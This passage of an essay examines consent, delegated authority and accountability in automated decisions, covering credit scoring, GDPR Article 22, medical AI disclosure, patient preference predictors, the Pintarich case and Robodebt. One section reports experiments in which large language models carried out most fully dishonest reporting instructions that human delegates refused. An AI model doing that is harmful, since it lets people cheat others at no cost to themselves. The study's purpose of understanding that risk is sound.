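Whether Priya ticked the box voluntarily depends on her alternatives. If every lender available to her uses a score, she can only agree or go without a car, even though nobody threatened her. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) cites studies suggesting that people get into the habit of consenting without thinking, partly because they can't get what they want otherwise. If Priya ticked the box only to reach the next screen, she hardly authorised anything.

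### What a better form can't fix

The lender could explain the process more clearly in a short video and check Priya's understanding with a quiz, but she might still have no real alternative. Suppose the lender charges 8 per cent interest to applicants who let software read their bank statements and 14 per cent to everyone else. The safest borrowers agree first, because they have nothing to hide. The remaining applicants are then riskier on average, so the lender raises their rate to 18 per cent, and more of them agree. Each person who agrees makes refusal more expensive for the rest, until hardly anyone can afford to refuse.

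Leaving people without an alternative doesn't always wrong them. Cohen imagines a future in which no doctor makes diagnoses without AI, so a patient who refuses it goes without care. If AI produced better results for everyone, he argues, patients would have no more claim to the old method than to an outdated test. That seems right, but in this argument the AI's results, not the patients' consent, justify using it.

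Unequal power is also a problem. The lender writes the terms, and Priya can't offer six months of payslips in place of her shopping history. A benefits claimant has even less power, because she can't take her claim to a competing agency. An employee may worry about what her employer will think if she refuses.

Priya also can't foresee what software will infer from her data. She knows that her bank statements show pharmacy purchases, but until it trained the model, even the lender didn't know that small purchases at three in the morning predict missed payments. The lender can't disclose a pattern it hasn't discovered, and a general warning that software may "draw conclusions" doesn't help her decide whether to consent.

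Finally, the model may change after Priya agrees to it. This doesn't matter for a single decision that takes ten seconds. But if the lender rescores her every month to set a credit limit, she may agree to one model in March and be subject to another in June. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) distinguishes locked systems, whose parameters developers freeze, from adaptive ones, which keep learning in use. With an adaptive system, Priya can't know what model she is agreeing to for next year. Asking her again after every update would encourage more thoughtless clicks. The lender could instead ask her to accept changes within stated limits, such as no new kinds of data, and ask again only before exceeding them.

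### Explicit consent under Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22(2)(c), an organisation may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents. It may also do so if the decision is necessary for a contract or if a law authorises it.

The Regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Explicit consent also needs an express statement. Priya's tick might qualify if the text clearly described the automated decision, but a box the lender had ticked for her would not. She may withdraw her consent at any time, but this doesn't reverse a decision the lender has already made.

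Under Article 22(3), someone who consents to an automated decision keeps at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Priya could therefore ask for a person to look at her application, explain that a night nurse's pay varies from month to month, and ask the lender to reconsider.

These safeguards also apply when the lender relies on the contract exception, so ticking the consent box may give Priya little extra protection. Consent matters more for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which an organisation may use in a fully automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. UK law has relied even less on consent since February 2026. It now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

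### Does a doctor have to mention the software?

Cohen imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate instead of monitoring his cancer. She explains the operation and its risks thoroughly, but doesn't mention that her recommendation is based on an AI system's analysis of his records. Has he given informed consent?

US states are roughly evenly divided between two standards. Some require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and others what a reasonable patient would find material. Cohen concludes that under either standard, existing case law generally doesn't require doctors to disclose that AI helped them form a recommendation. Doctors also draw on journal articles, half-remembered lectures and their last thirty patients, and no court expects them to list all of these. He finds a duty to disclose more plausible, though still uncertain, in four situations:

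- The patient asks whether the doctor used AI, and the doctor misleads him.
- The AI is effectively in charge. This resembles cases in which a patient agreed to one surgeon and another operated.
- The hospital uses the AI to save money at the patient's expense, which resembles an undisclosed conflict of interest.
- The doctor has no good reason to believe that the AI's recommendations are sound.

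The last point doesn't require the doctor to understand how the AI works. A patient would want to know if his doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. But doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works. Unlike the toy, aspirin has good evidence behind it, and Cohen suggests that regulatory approval or clinical trials could provide such evidence for AI.

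Even if doctors had a duty to disclose AI use, few patients would win in court, because a patient would have to show that an undisclosed risk had materialised and that he would have chosen differently had he known about it. If lawmakers or courts reshape the law, Cohen would have doctors disclose AI use mainly where evidence for the system is lacking or where a hospital or insurer limits their freedom to disregard it. A later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024), bases its proposals on shared decision-making between doctor and patient.

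One objection to disclosure is that patients don't consent to every instrument. Cohen cites a court that required no separate consent for forceps during a birth, because they were a tool for carrying out the treatment the patient had accepted. Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) replies that working with an AI model differs from looking something up in a journal, and that patients should know how and why doctors arrive at recommendations. This reply is persuasive when software recommends a treatment, which forceps don't do, but less so when it only sharpens an X-ray.

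Software can also favour some values over others. Hatherley gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranks treatments likely to prolong life above those likely to preserve its quality. He answers that textbooks contain such preferences too, and doctors don't have to disclose which textbooks they read. But a patient needs to know that he faces a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Telling him only that the doctor used Watson would help him very little, and the doctor can explain the choice without mentioning it.

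Hatherley rejects a general duty to disclose and worries that it would protect hospitals more than patients. If a system is unreliable for some patients, the hospital should fix it or stop using it. A signed form might let the hospital claim that patients had accepted the risk, but it wouldn't make a biased diagnosis fair. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, similarly want to separate respect for patients' autonomy from the duties to benefit them and treat them justly.

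Hatherley makes a strong argument against substituting disclosure for safety, but a hospital can provide both. Cohen describes a possible case in which a system trained on too few Black women gives them worse breast cancer recommendations than it gives white women, but still better ones than they would get without it. Withdrawing the system would harm these women, and they have good reason to want to know about its weakness.

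### A right to refuse AI diagnosis

In 2020 Ploug and Holm proposed a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. A patient could insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, although the physicians could still use equipment that contains AI. Ploug and Holm based this right on the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, on the bias and opacity of AI systems, and on rational concerns about AI's future effects on society.

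Ploug and Holm now think the right to refuse AI diagnosis is best justified as a political right. Someone who fears that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis could refuse for that reason, even if the AI would diagnose her more accurately. Her concerns would have to meet standards of rationality and public reason.

Hatherley objects that this argument would justify too many rights of refusal. Patients also have rational concerns about how insurers manage care, but they have no right to refuse every practice that insurers' rules have shaped. Hospitals would also have to maintain parallel services with and without AI, which could divert money from other patients' care. A hospital that had to decide whose fears were rational would end up judging its patients' politics. Basing the right on individual autonomy would avoid that problem, but hospitals would still have to pay for the parallel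 services.

Ploug and Holm themselves see weaknesses in the right to refuse. Refusing doesn't correct the AI's mistakes, and patients who refuse give up the AI's benefits, so fewer will refuse as AI improves. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from a second, independent AI. As with a doctor and an AI, this helps only if the two systems make different mistakes, which is less likely if developers trained both on the same scans.

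The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance recommends that informed consent cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, and that people who refuse still receive essential services. Holm (2024) says patients should at least have a right to know whether and how AI was involved in their care. In a 2025 commentary described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug and his co-authors call for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion.

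Article 22 of the GDPR is binding, but it applies only when no person contributes meaningfully to the decision. Such decisions are still unusual in medicine. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a clinician interpreting the result. A European clinic that let such a system decide alone who sees a specialist would probably need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits this in the public interest.

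### When the patient can't answer

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

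In many places the guiding principle is substituted judgment, which asks relatives to decide as the patient would have decided. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) found that relatives get this wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues report that they do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that the patient's wishes matter most in these cases, because a clearly better treatment would settle the matter. These accuracy figures are limited because researchers can check relatives' guesses only against the answers of people who can still give them, usually about hypothetical illnesses, and those people might feel differently if they became ill.

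Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then link these preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Doctors would enter S's characteristics, and the model might estimate that 70 per cent of similar women would refuse tube feeding. Earp and colleagues think such a model could well predict patients' preferences more accurately than most relatives do. But if doctors withdrew feeding from every such woman, they would act against the wishes of 30 in 100.

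Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version called P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model by training it further on text by or about the patient. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more often. The model would then predict which treatments S would want, how much she would want her family involved, and how certain she would be. It might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even though most women like her would not.

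When Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, they knew of no one who had built or tested one. Similar models had imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the academic writing of three of the proposal's authors. But reproducing a philosopher's style of argument is very different from predicting whether a young woman would accept a feeding tube. A P4 might also sound so much like S that her family trusted it more than its accuracy justified. Earp and colleagues argue that it would only have to be somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Researchers could test its accuracy by asking people about treatments and comparing their answers with the predictions of models that hadn't seen those answers.

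Accurate predictions wouldn't end the dispute. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should therefore choose it. Critics of the original predictor argue that respecting S's autonomy means deciding on the basis of her own values and reasons. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), correlations with race, age or income are the wrong basis for the decision. On the strictest version of this view, relying on a prediction based on S's age fails to respect her even if the prediction is right, because her age wasn't her reason.

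Relatives generalise too, for instance when they say that no young person would want to live like this. A P4 partly answers the critics because it uses S's own words. But if she wrote clearly about tube feeding, her family could read that themselves, and if she wrote only about work and holidays, its prediction would be a guess. A P4 would be most useful if it could find a consistent attitude to dependence or risk across thousands of messages that nobody has time to read.

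Consent is something a person does, so even a perfect prediction of it isn't consent. A bank that knows for certain that Priya would sign a loan agreement still can't sign it for her. A husband's correct guess isn't consent either, so this doesn't show that relatives should decide instead of a model. But it does mean that S's wishes about how the decision is made matter too. She might have preferred her husband to decide, even if he was more likely than the model to be wrong.

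The best solution is to ask people while they can still answer. S could have agreed to a P4, chosen which messages it could use, and said whether it should advise her family or settle their disagreements. Her advance agreement would have been real consent to an automated decision. Without that consent, Earp and colleagues would let a surrogate permit the use of her data. But S's husband and parents already disagree about the feeding tube, and they might also disagree about whether she would have wanted anyone to read her emails.

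### Alternatives to consent

People who can't give real consent still need protection. Crick points out that someone may not know that AI influenced a decision about her, and that a general explanation of the system may not help her challenge the result. He argues that the whole system should be designed to provide notice, reasons, a way to challenge decisions, and redress. The table applies four possible protections to Priya's loan.

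| Protection | What it adds to consent | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Refused applicants can compare their experiences and discover a pattern | Someone who knows about the score but can't avoid it |
| Right to opt out | Someone with a strong objection can avoid the score without everyone else having to make a choice | Someone who needs the money before a loan officer is free |
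| Contestability | Someone can respond to an inference that nobody foresaw | Someone who doesn't know how to challenge a decision or can't afford to wait |
| Collective approval | Borrowers can set terms that none of them could negotiate alone | A minority whose interests differ from the majority's |

An opt-out gives applicants a real choice only if a human decision is about as quick and cheap as the automated one. If a human decision takes six weeks, Priya will choose the software. The lender also must not treat opting out as a sign of risk, or applicants will face the same pressure as they did over their bank statements.

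Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, has an advantage over consent because it comes after the decision. When Priya ticks the box, she doesn't know what the software will infer or whether she will have reason to object. After the refusal, she knows what she has lost, and if the lender tells her that irregular income lowered her score, she can show that her pay varies because of night shifts. She also needs a reviewer who can change the decision and who answers before the dealer sells the car to someone else.

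But the right to contest a decision doesn't help someone who objects to being scored at all, and it leaves the rules in place for the next applicant. The people affected could change the rules together. For example, a panel of borrowers might ban lenders from using pharmacy purchases or charging people more for keeping their bank statements private, which would remove the pressure that individual consent creates. This goes further than the public approval Green proposes for government algorithms, because the people being scored would have their own say.

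A majority can still approve a system that harms a minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers have steady salaries and would get cheaper loans, while 100 work irregular shifts and would pay more. A vote would favour the system, so shift workers need seats on the panel and a right to challenge their own scores. Individual consent remains valuable where people can realistically refuse. A healthy person deciding whether a P4 may read her emails has time to think and can say no without losing her medical care.

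## Who may hand a decision to a machine, and who answers for it?

A lender can at least cite the consent box an applicant ticked as its authority to score them. A benefits agency doesn't ask claimants for permission, because its power to stop their payments comes from legislation, which gives that power to a particular person, usually a minister or the head of the agency. To let software use the power, the agency has to show that this person was allowed to delegate it.

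### Passing power down a chain

Delegated authority is a power to decide that its holder has given to someone else, within limits, and can take back. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes an example. Parliament lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel some or all of the interest on overdue tax. One person can't consider every request, so the Commissioner delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

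Nobody in such a chain can pass on more power than they have. Mr Celantano could cancel interest only because Parliament had let the Commissioner do so. Organisations often add limits when they delegate power, and staff can misunderstand them. Mr Celantano believed that a senior officer had to approve any cancellation above A$75,000, although in law he could cancel the whole amount. The people higher up still have to supervise how others use the power, and they can take it back. Doing so mainly affects future cases, because a decision already made with proper authority usually stands.

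An official given discretion by law may not hand it to someone else. In 1970 an English court set aside a housing minister's refusal of permission to quarry good farmland. He refused such permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, so he had in effect let his colleague make a decision that was his to make. A caseworker who stops payments whenever a fraud score exceeds 70 is in much the same position. She may take the score into account, and her agency may adopt a general policy about high scores, but she has to remain willing to depart from that policy when a claimant gives her a reason.

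A legislature can change this by authorising software to decide. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 Australian federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer. The law then treats the computer's output as the officer's own decision, which settles its validity even if no one has thought about it.

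The rule against giving discretion away is a rule of public law. A private lender can usually automate its lending decisions without asking who inside the company holds the power to decide, as long as it obeys the laws on credit, data and discrimination.

### Is software a delegate or a tool?

Software makes a poor delegate because it takes on no obligations. An agency can limit, supervise and remove a program, much as it can a junior officer. But an officer also accepts the task, may notice that a case is unlike anything her instructions covered, and can lose her job for abusing her power.

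If the machine is only a tool, the decision belongs to the official who uses it. That is easy to accept when she works out a figure on a calculator and then considers what to do. It is harder to accept when she types in a name and a program calculates the sum, writes the letter and sends it. This difficulty cost an Australian taxpayer a considerable amount of money.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both men, Mr Celantano, who worked at the office, entered information into a template for bulk letters. He meant to give Mr Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest, but the system produced a letter in which the Deputy Commissioner agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum that included estimated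 interest. Mr Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*, the system wouldn't have let him change the wording or the interest figure.

Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last permitted day. In May 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only part of the interest, and he went to court, arguing that it had already made its decision in the letter.

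All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the office had made no decision about the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but neither Mr Celantano nor anyone else had reached the conclusion. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair and thought such cases unlikely to arise often. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

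Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If Mr Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake because he hadn't read it, the office could hardly have claimed there was no decision. A court order is also still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr doubted that the problem would stay rare, since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

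Kerr's approach is better for the people affected. Under the majority's test, an agency can disown its software's mistakes while the citizen, and perhaps his bank, bears the loss from relying on them. Taken further, the test could prevent a court from reviewing an automated decision, because a notice that nobody had thought about might not count as a decision. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on this problem in Australian law, argues for a more flexible reading of "decision". The majority left room for this by accepting that their definition might not suit every legal issue.

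Agencies can already ask the courts to treat some mistaken decisions as invalid, which helps answer the objection that, on Kerr's view, a faulty template could cancel millions of dollars of debt by accident. Kerr pointed out that the Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that the decision was invalid and claimed instead that there had never been a decision.

### Lawful, but legitimate?

*Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that US agencies can use machine learning within existing administrative law. US courts let Congress delegate power if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide its use, and they are most suspicious of delegation to private parties with interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no interests of its own, and that its designers must state its goal with mathematical precision, which is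 more guidance than most officials get. On fair procedure, US courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how much extra safeguards would reduce mistakes, and what those safeguards would cost the government. An accurate, well-tested system could do well under that test.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is less hopeful, largely because she looks at what agencies had done. Programmers working on Colorado's benefits system encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Some patients with breast or cervical cancer lost medical cover because of income limits that weren't in any statute. Legislators hadn't chosen these rules, and the public had no chance to comment on them. A programmer who misreads a policy effectively makes a new one. Citron would require agencies to test their systems, keep a record of the rules applied in each case, and have hearing officers explain in detail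 why they relied on a computer's decision.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Coglianese and Lehr describe what the law permits if people in authority choose the goal and check the results, while Citron describes what happens when they don't. An agency could satisfy both, but only if it has staff who understand both the code and the statute.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher of law John Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, can erode both. This problem would remain even if the system were lawful and accurate. The process may be hidden because an agency keeps its data and methods secret, or opaque because nobody could follow it even with full access. Danaher doubts that either resisting the technology or adapting people or institutions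 to it will be enough.

Most citizens can't follow a tax tribunal's reasoning, so public understanding of algorithmic decisions can't mean that everyone grasps every step. It may be enough that independent experts can examine the process and that ordinary people can take part through representatives and appeals. Publishing a hidden process would help meet this standard, but the standard is harder to meet with a model that no expert can explain. Even a formula that fits in one sentence can do great harm if the people it affects can't see or challenge it.

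### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government approved a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits as far back as 2010. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how it came about.

The Department of Human Services obtained each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. Suppose a student works for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 each, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid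 A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The department bills her for A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

Income averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Many recipients were students or casual workers. An expert witness to the Commission wrote in *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work.

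The student could avoid the bill by proving what she had earned in each fortnight. In a passage of the Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, Holmes criticised this demand as utterly unreasonable. People had to account for periods up to five years earlier, although nobody had warned them at the time that they would need the evidence. A government that claims a debt ordinarily has to prove it, but the department treated a discrepancy as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

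Compliance officers might have caught such errors, because their job was to investigate cases, check discrepancies and contact the people involved. But in the scheme's online phase, the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The software couldn't make up for the officers' absence. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed fixed until a person changed them.

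Estimates of Robodebt's scale vary with what people count. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* says more than 440,000 people were caught up in the scheme, and the BBC's *Robodebt* says over half a million were affected. Some reports say the government recovered A$1.76 billion, but that figure seems to include debts it cancelled before people had paid them.

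Some people took out loans or sold their cars to pay. The Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

The scheme ended after the Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. The government settled a class action in 2020 for about A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. After the Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme's promoters had promised to recover.

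### The choice before the program

The Robodebt software did what officials had designed it to do. The debts would have been just as false and unlawful if the department had hired 400 clerks to divide annual incomes by 26. Automation let the department raise debts in vast numbers without anyone having to look at a payslip, and it removed the people who might have objected.

The law had never allowed anyone to establish a debt by averaging alone, so nobody had that power to delegate to clerks or software. The Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In 2015, before the program had sent any notices, officials were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. During that work, a general manager at the Department of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services staff, according to the *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* from Australia's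 National Anti-Corruption Commission. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that he knew of the 2014 advice.

Outside supervision also failed, because it depends on what insiders are willing to reveal. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into the scheme in 2017, a second official intentionally misled the investigation.

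Robodebt is therefore a problem for both Citron's remedy and Coglianese and Lehr's optimism. Comparing the code with the policy would have found no fault, because the programmers had encoded the policy correctly, but the policy itself broke the law. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission said every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful and include any legal advice on the point. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

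These are good proposals, and a reader of the published formula could have spotted the problem in minutes. But publication can't make a government care about the problem. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney concludes that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

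Holding individuals to account has been slow. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which published its findings in March 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people. It didn't refer either official for prosecution, because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence couldn't prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Those cleared included former prime minister Scott Morrison, the minister in charge in 2015. The commission attributed his failure to recognise the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

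### Can a harm have nobody to answer for it?

At least investigators could trace Robodebt to people who knew what they were doing. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued in *The Responsibility Gap*, from 2004, that this won't always be possible with machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means that they can predict its behaviour and influence it.
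2. Some machines learn while in use, and neither their makers nor their operators can predict or influence everything they will come to do.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of what these machines do.
4. So nobody is responsible for it, although we would ordinarily expect someone to be.

Suppose the benefits agency buys a fraud score that adjusts itself every night. Over several months, it starts treating frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. A woman who has moved three times to escape a violent partner loses her payments. No programmer wrote that rule, the supplier's tests couldn't have revealed it, and the caseworker saw only the score. If Matthias is right, society has to either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

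Some philosophers reply that someone is always answerable. The manager who let a self-adjusting score determine people's income knew it might change in ways nobody could foresee. She can be to blame for taking that risk even though she didn't foresee this particular result, just as someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame whichever child it bites. Like tracing, this reply bases her responsibility on a choice she did control, so it rejects the first premise.

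This argument is convincing when somebody has been careless, but suppose the manager took every reasonable precaution, including hiring good testers, capping the number of automatic suspensions and checking samples every week. If blame requires a fault, she isn't to blame for the woman's loss. Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that blame is only one part of responsibility. We can still demand that the manager explain what happened, put it right and change the system, even if she did nothing wrong. That seems the most useful point for the woman, who needs her payments back more urgently than she needs someone to blame.

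Another approach is to assign responsibility in advance. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficient standing agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. The benefits agency could likewise have a named director sign to accept responsibility for the score before it is used. A director who is responsible for the score will probably ask for better tests.

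Her signature can commit her to cover a loss or resign, but it can't make her guilty, because nobody becomes negligent by making a promise. The law already partly separates liability from guilt. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, some forms of liability for damages require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. An agency could therefore compensate every victim of its software without finding anyone at fault, though many victims would feel that compensation alone was not enough.

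In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. Nobody is to blame for some of the harms that machines cause, such as those from an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented. When blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour is not enough to keep its risks at a morally acceptable level.

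The agency should therefore ask whether it is acceptable for a score to wrongly stop one payment in ten, since that question leads directly to repairing the score or withdrawing it. Finding someone to blame would leave the next claimant just as exposed. The proposal's weakness is that someone has to decide which risks are acceptable, and the people who bear them may disagree with the people who benefit. Whoever decides should have to defend the decision to those who bear the risks. The argument against responsibility gaps therefore makes it more important that someone answers for the design, because it leaves fewer individual failures for which anyone can be blamed.

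### The nearest person

Organisations often blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

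One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators took a light on the control panel to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They acted on this mistaken belief and made the accident worse. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors, but the designers had given them a misleading panel and their employer had trained them poorly for such an emergency.

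Experiments on public opinion support part of Elish's account. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants put more blame on the one that had. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. People are therefore willing to blame a machine for a clear fault, but a human mistake in the same accident draws attention away from it.

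When a decision goes wrong, most caseworkers involved will have made some mistake, if only by signing it. An official with two minutes to review each suspension can't find an error in the score, but her signature is on the file when reporters ask who was responsible. Green warns that oversight rules have this effect, shifting accountability from managers to frontline staff. Still, the official shouldn't simply be excused, because signing whatever appears on her screen is also wrong. A fair inquiry would examine what she could have known and changed in two minutes, and then do the same for the people who set that limit.

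Sometimes the person who absorbs the damage doesn't work for the organisation. Mr Pintarich bore the consequences of a template he had never seen. Robodebt's recipients had to find old payslips to correct a calculation that officials had chosen, and debt collectors pursued some who couldn't. Elish wrote about operators, but the reversed burden of proof had a similar effect on claimants by turning the department's error into their failure to supply evidence.

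### What handing over does to people

Responsibility also matters before anything goes wrong, because people who feel answerable may behave better. Köbis and colleagues tested this in thirteen experiments with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

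| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3" | About 75% |
| Chose honest or dishonest examples for the machine to learn from | About half |
| Set a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | 12–16% |

The less precisely participants had to state the lie, the more of them cheated. They could move a dial towards "profit", for example, without writing that a 2 should become a 6. This held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

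In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. They didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the human agents to. But the human agents refused most of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out most of them. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the particular task reduced the models' compliance with these instructions but usually didn't eliminate it. Human delegates may refuse to act dishonestly, and an organisation that replaces them with software loses that protection unless it designs the software to refuse too.

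The stakes were small, and lying about dice is very different from taking away someone's benefits. The participants also kept the money they made by lying, whereas an official might only meet a target. Still, the settings resemble choices that managers make. A manager who wouldn't order staff to invent debts might well tell a supplier to "maximise recovered overpayments" and not ask how.

Support systems may also make people feel less responsible for decisions that are still theirs to make. In an experiment reported by Salatino and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked with no AI support, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. Both AIs influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible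 when working with either. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases, so they may have felt more involved than they said. The cadets knew that nobody would die, which limits how far the result applies to real operators.

People may also feel less responsible because they can't see that their work has any effect. The tutors Faas and colleagues followed doubted that their corrections mattered, even though they generally felt free to do the oversight in their own way. Giving a reviewer more freedom won't make her feel responsible if her decisions seem to have no effect.

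The benefits agency could therefore make managers approve the actual rule the software will apply, rather than a general goal, with worked examples of the people it will harm. The dice results suggest that fewer managers would then choose a dishonest rule. But about a quarter of the participants who had to write explicit rules still cheated, and Robodebt's officials had an explicit rule and advice that it was unlawful. For people like that, a signed rule would mainly help investigators find out who chose it.

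## What does the law count as human involvement?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and a token human signature doesn't exempt a decision. If a caseworker signs suspensions without reading them, European law may treat them as decisions made by software alone, even though she may be blamed for a wrong one.

According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision was "solely automated", and organisations must carry it out to comply. For example, an official's review of a claimant's file before payments are suspended has the first role, and a colleague's reconsideration of the suspension after the claimant complains has the second.

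### The three conditions of Article 22

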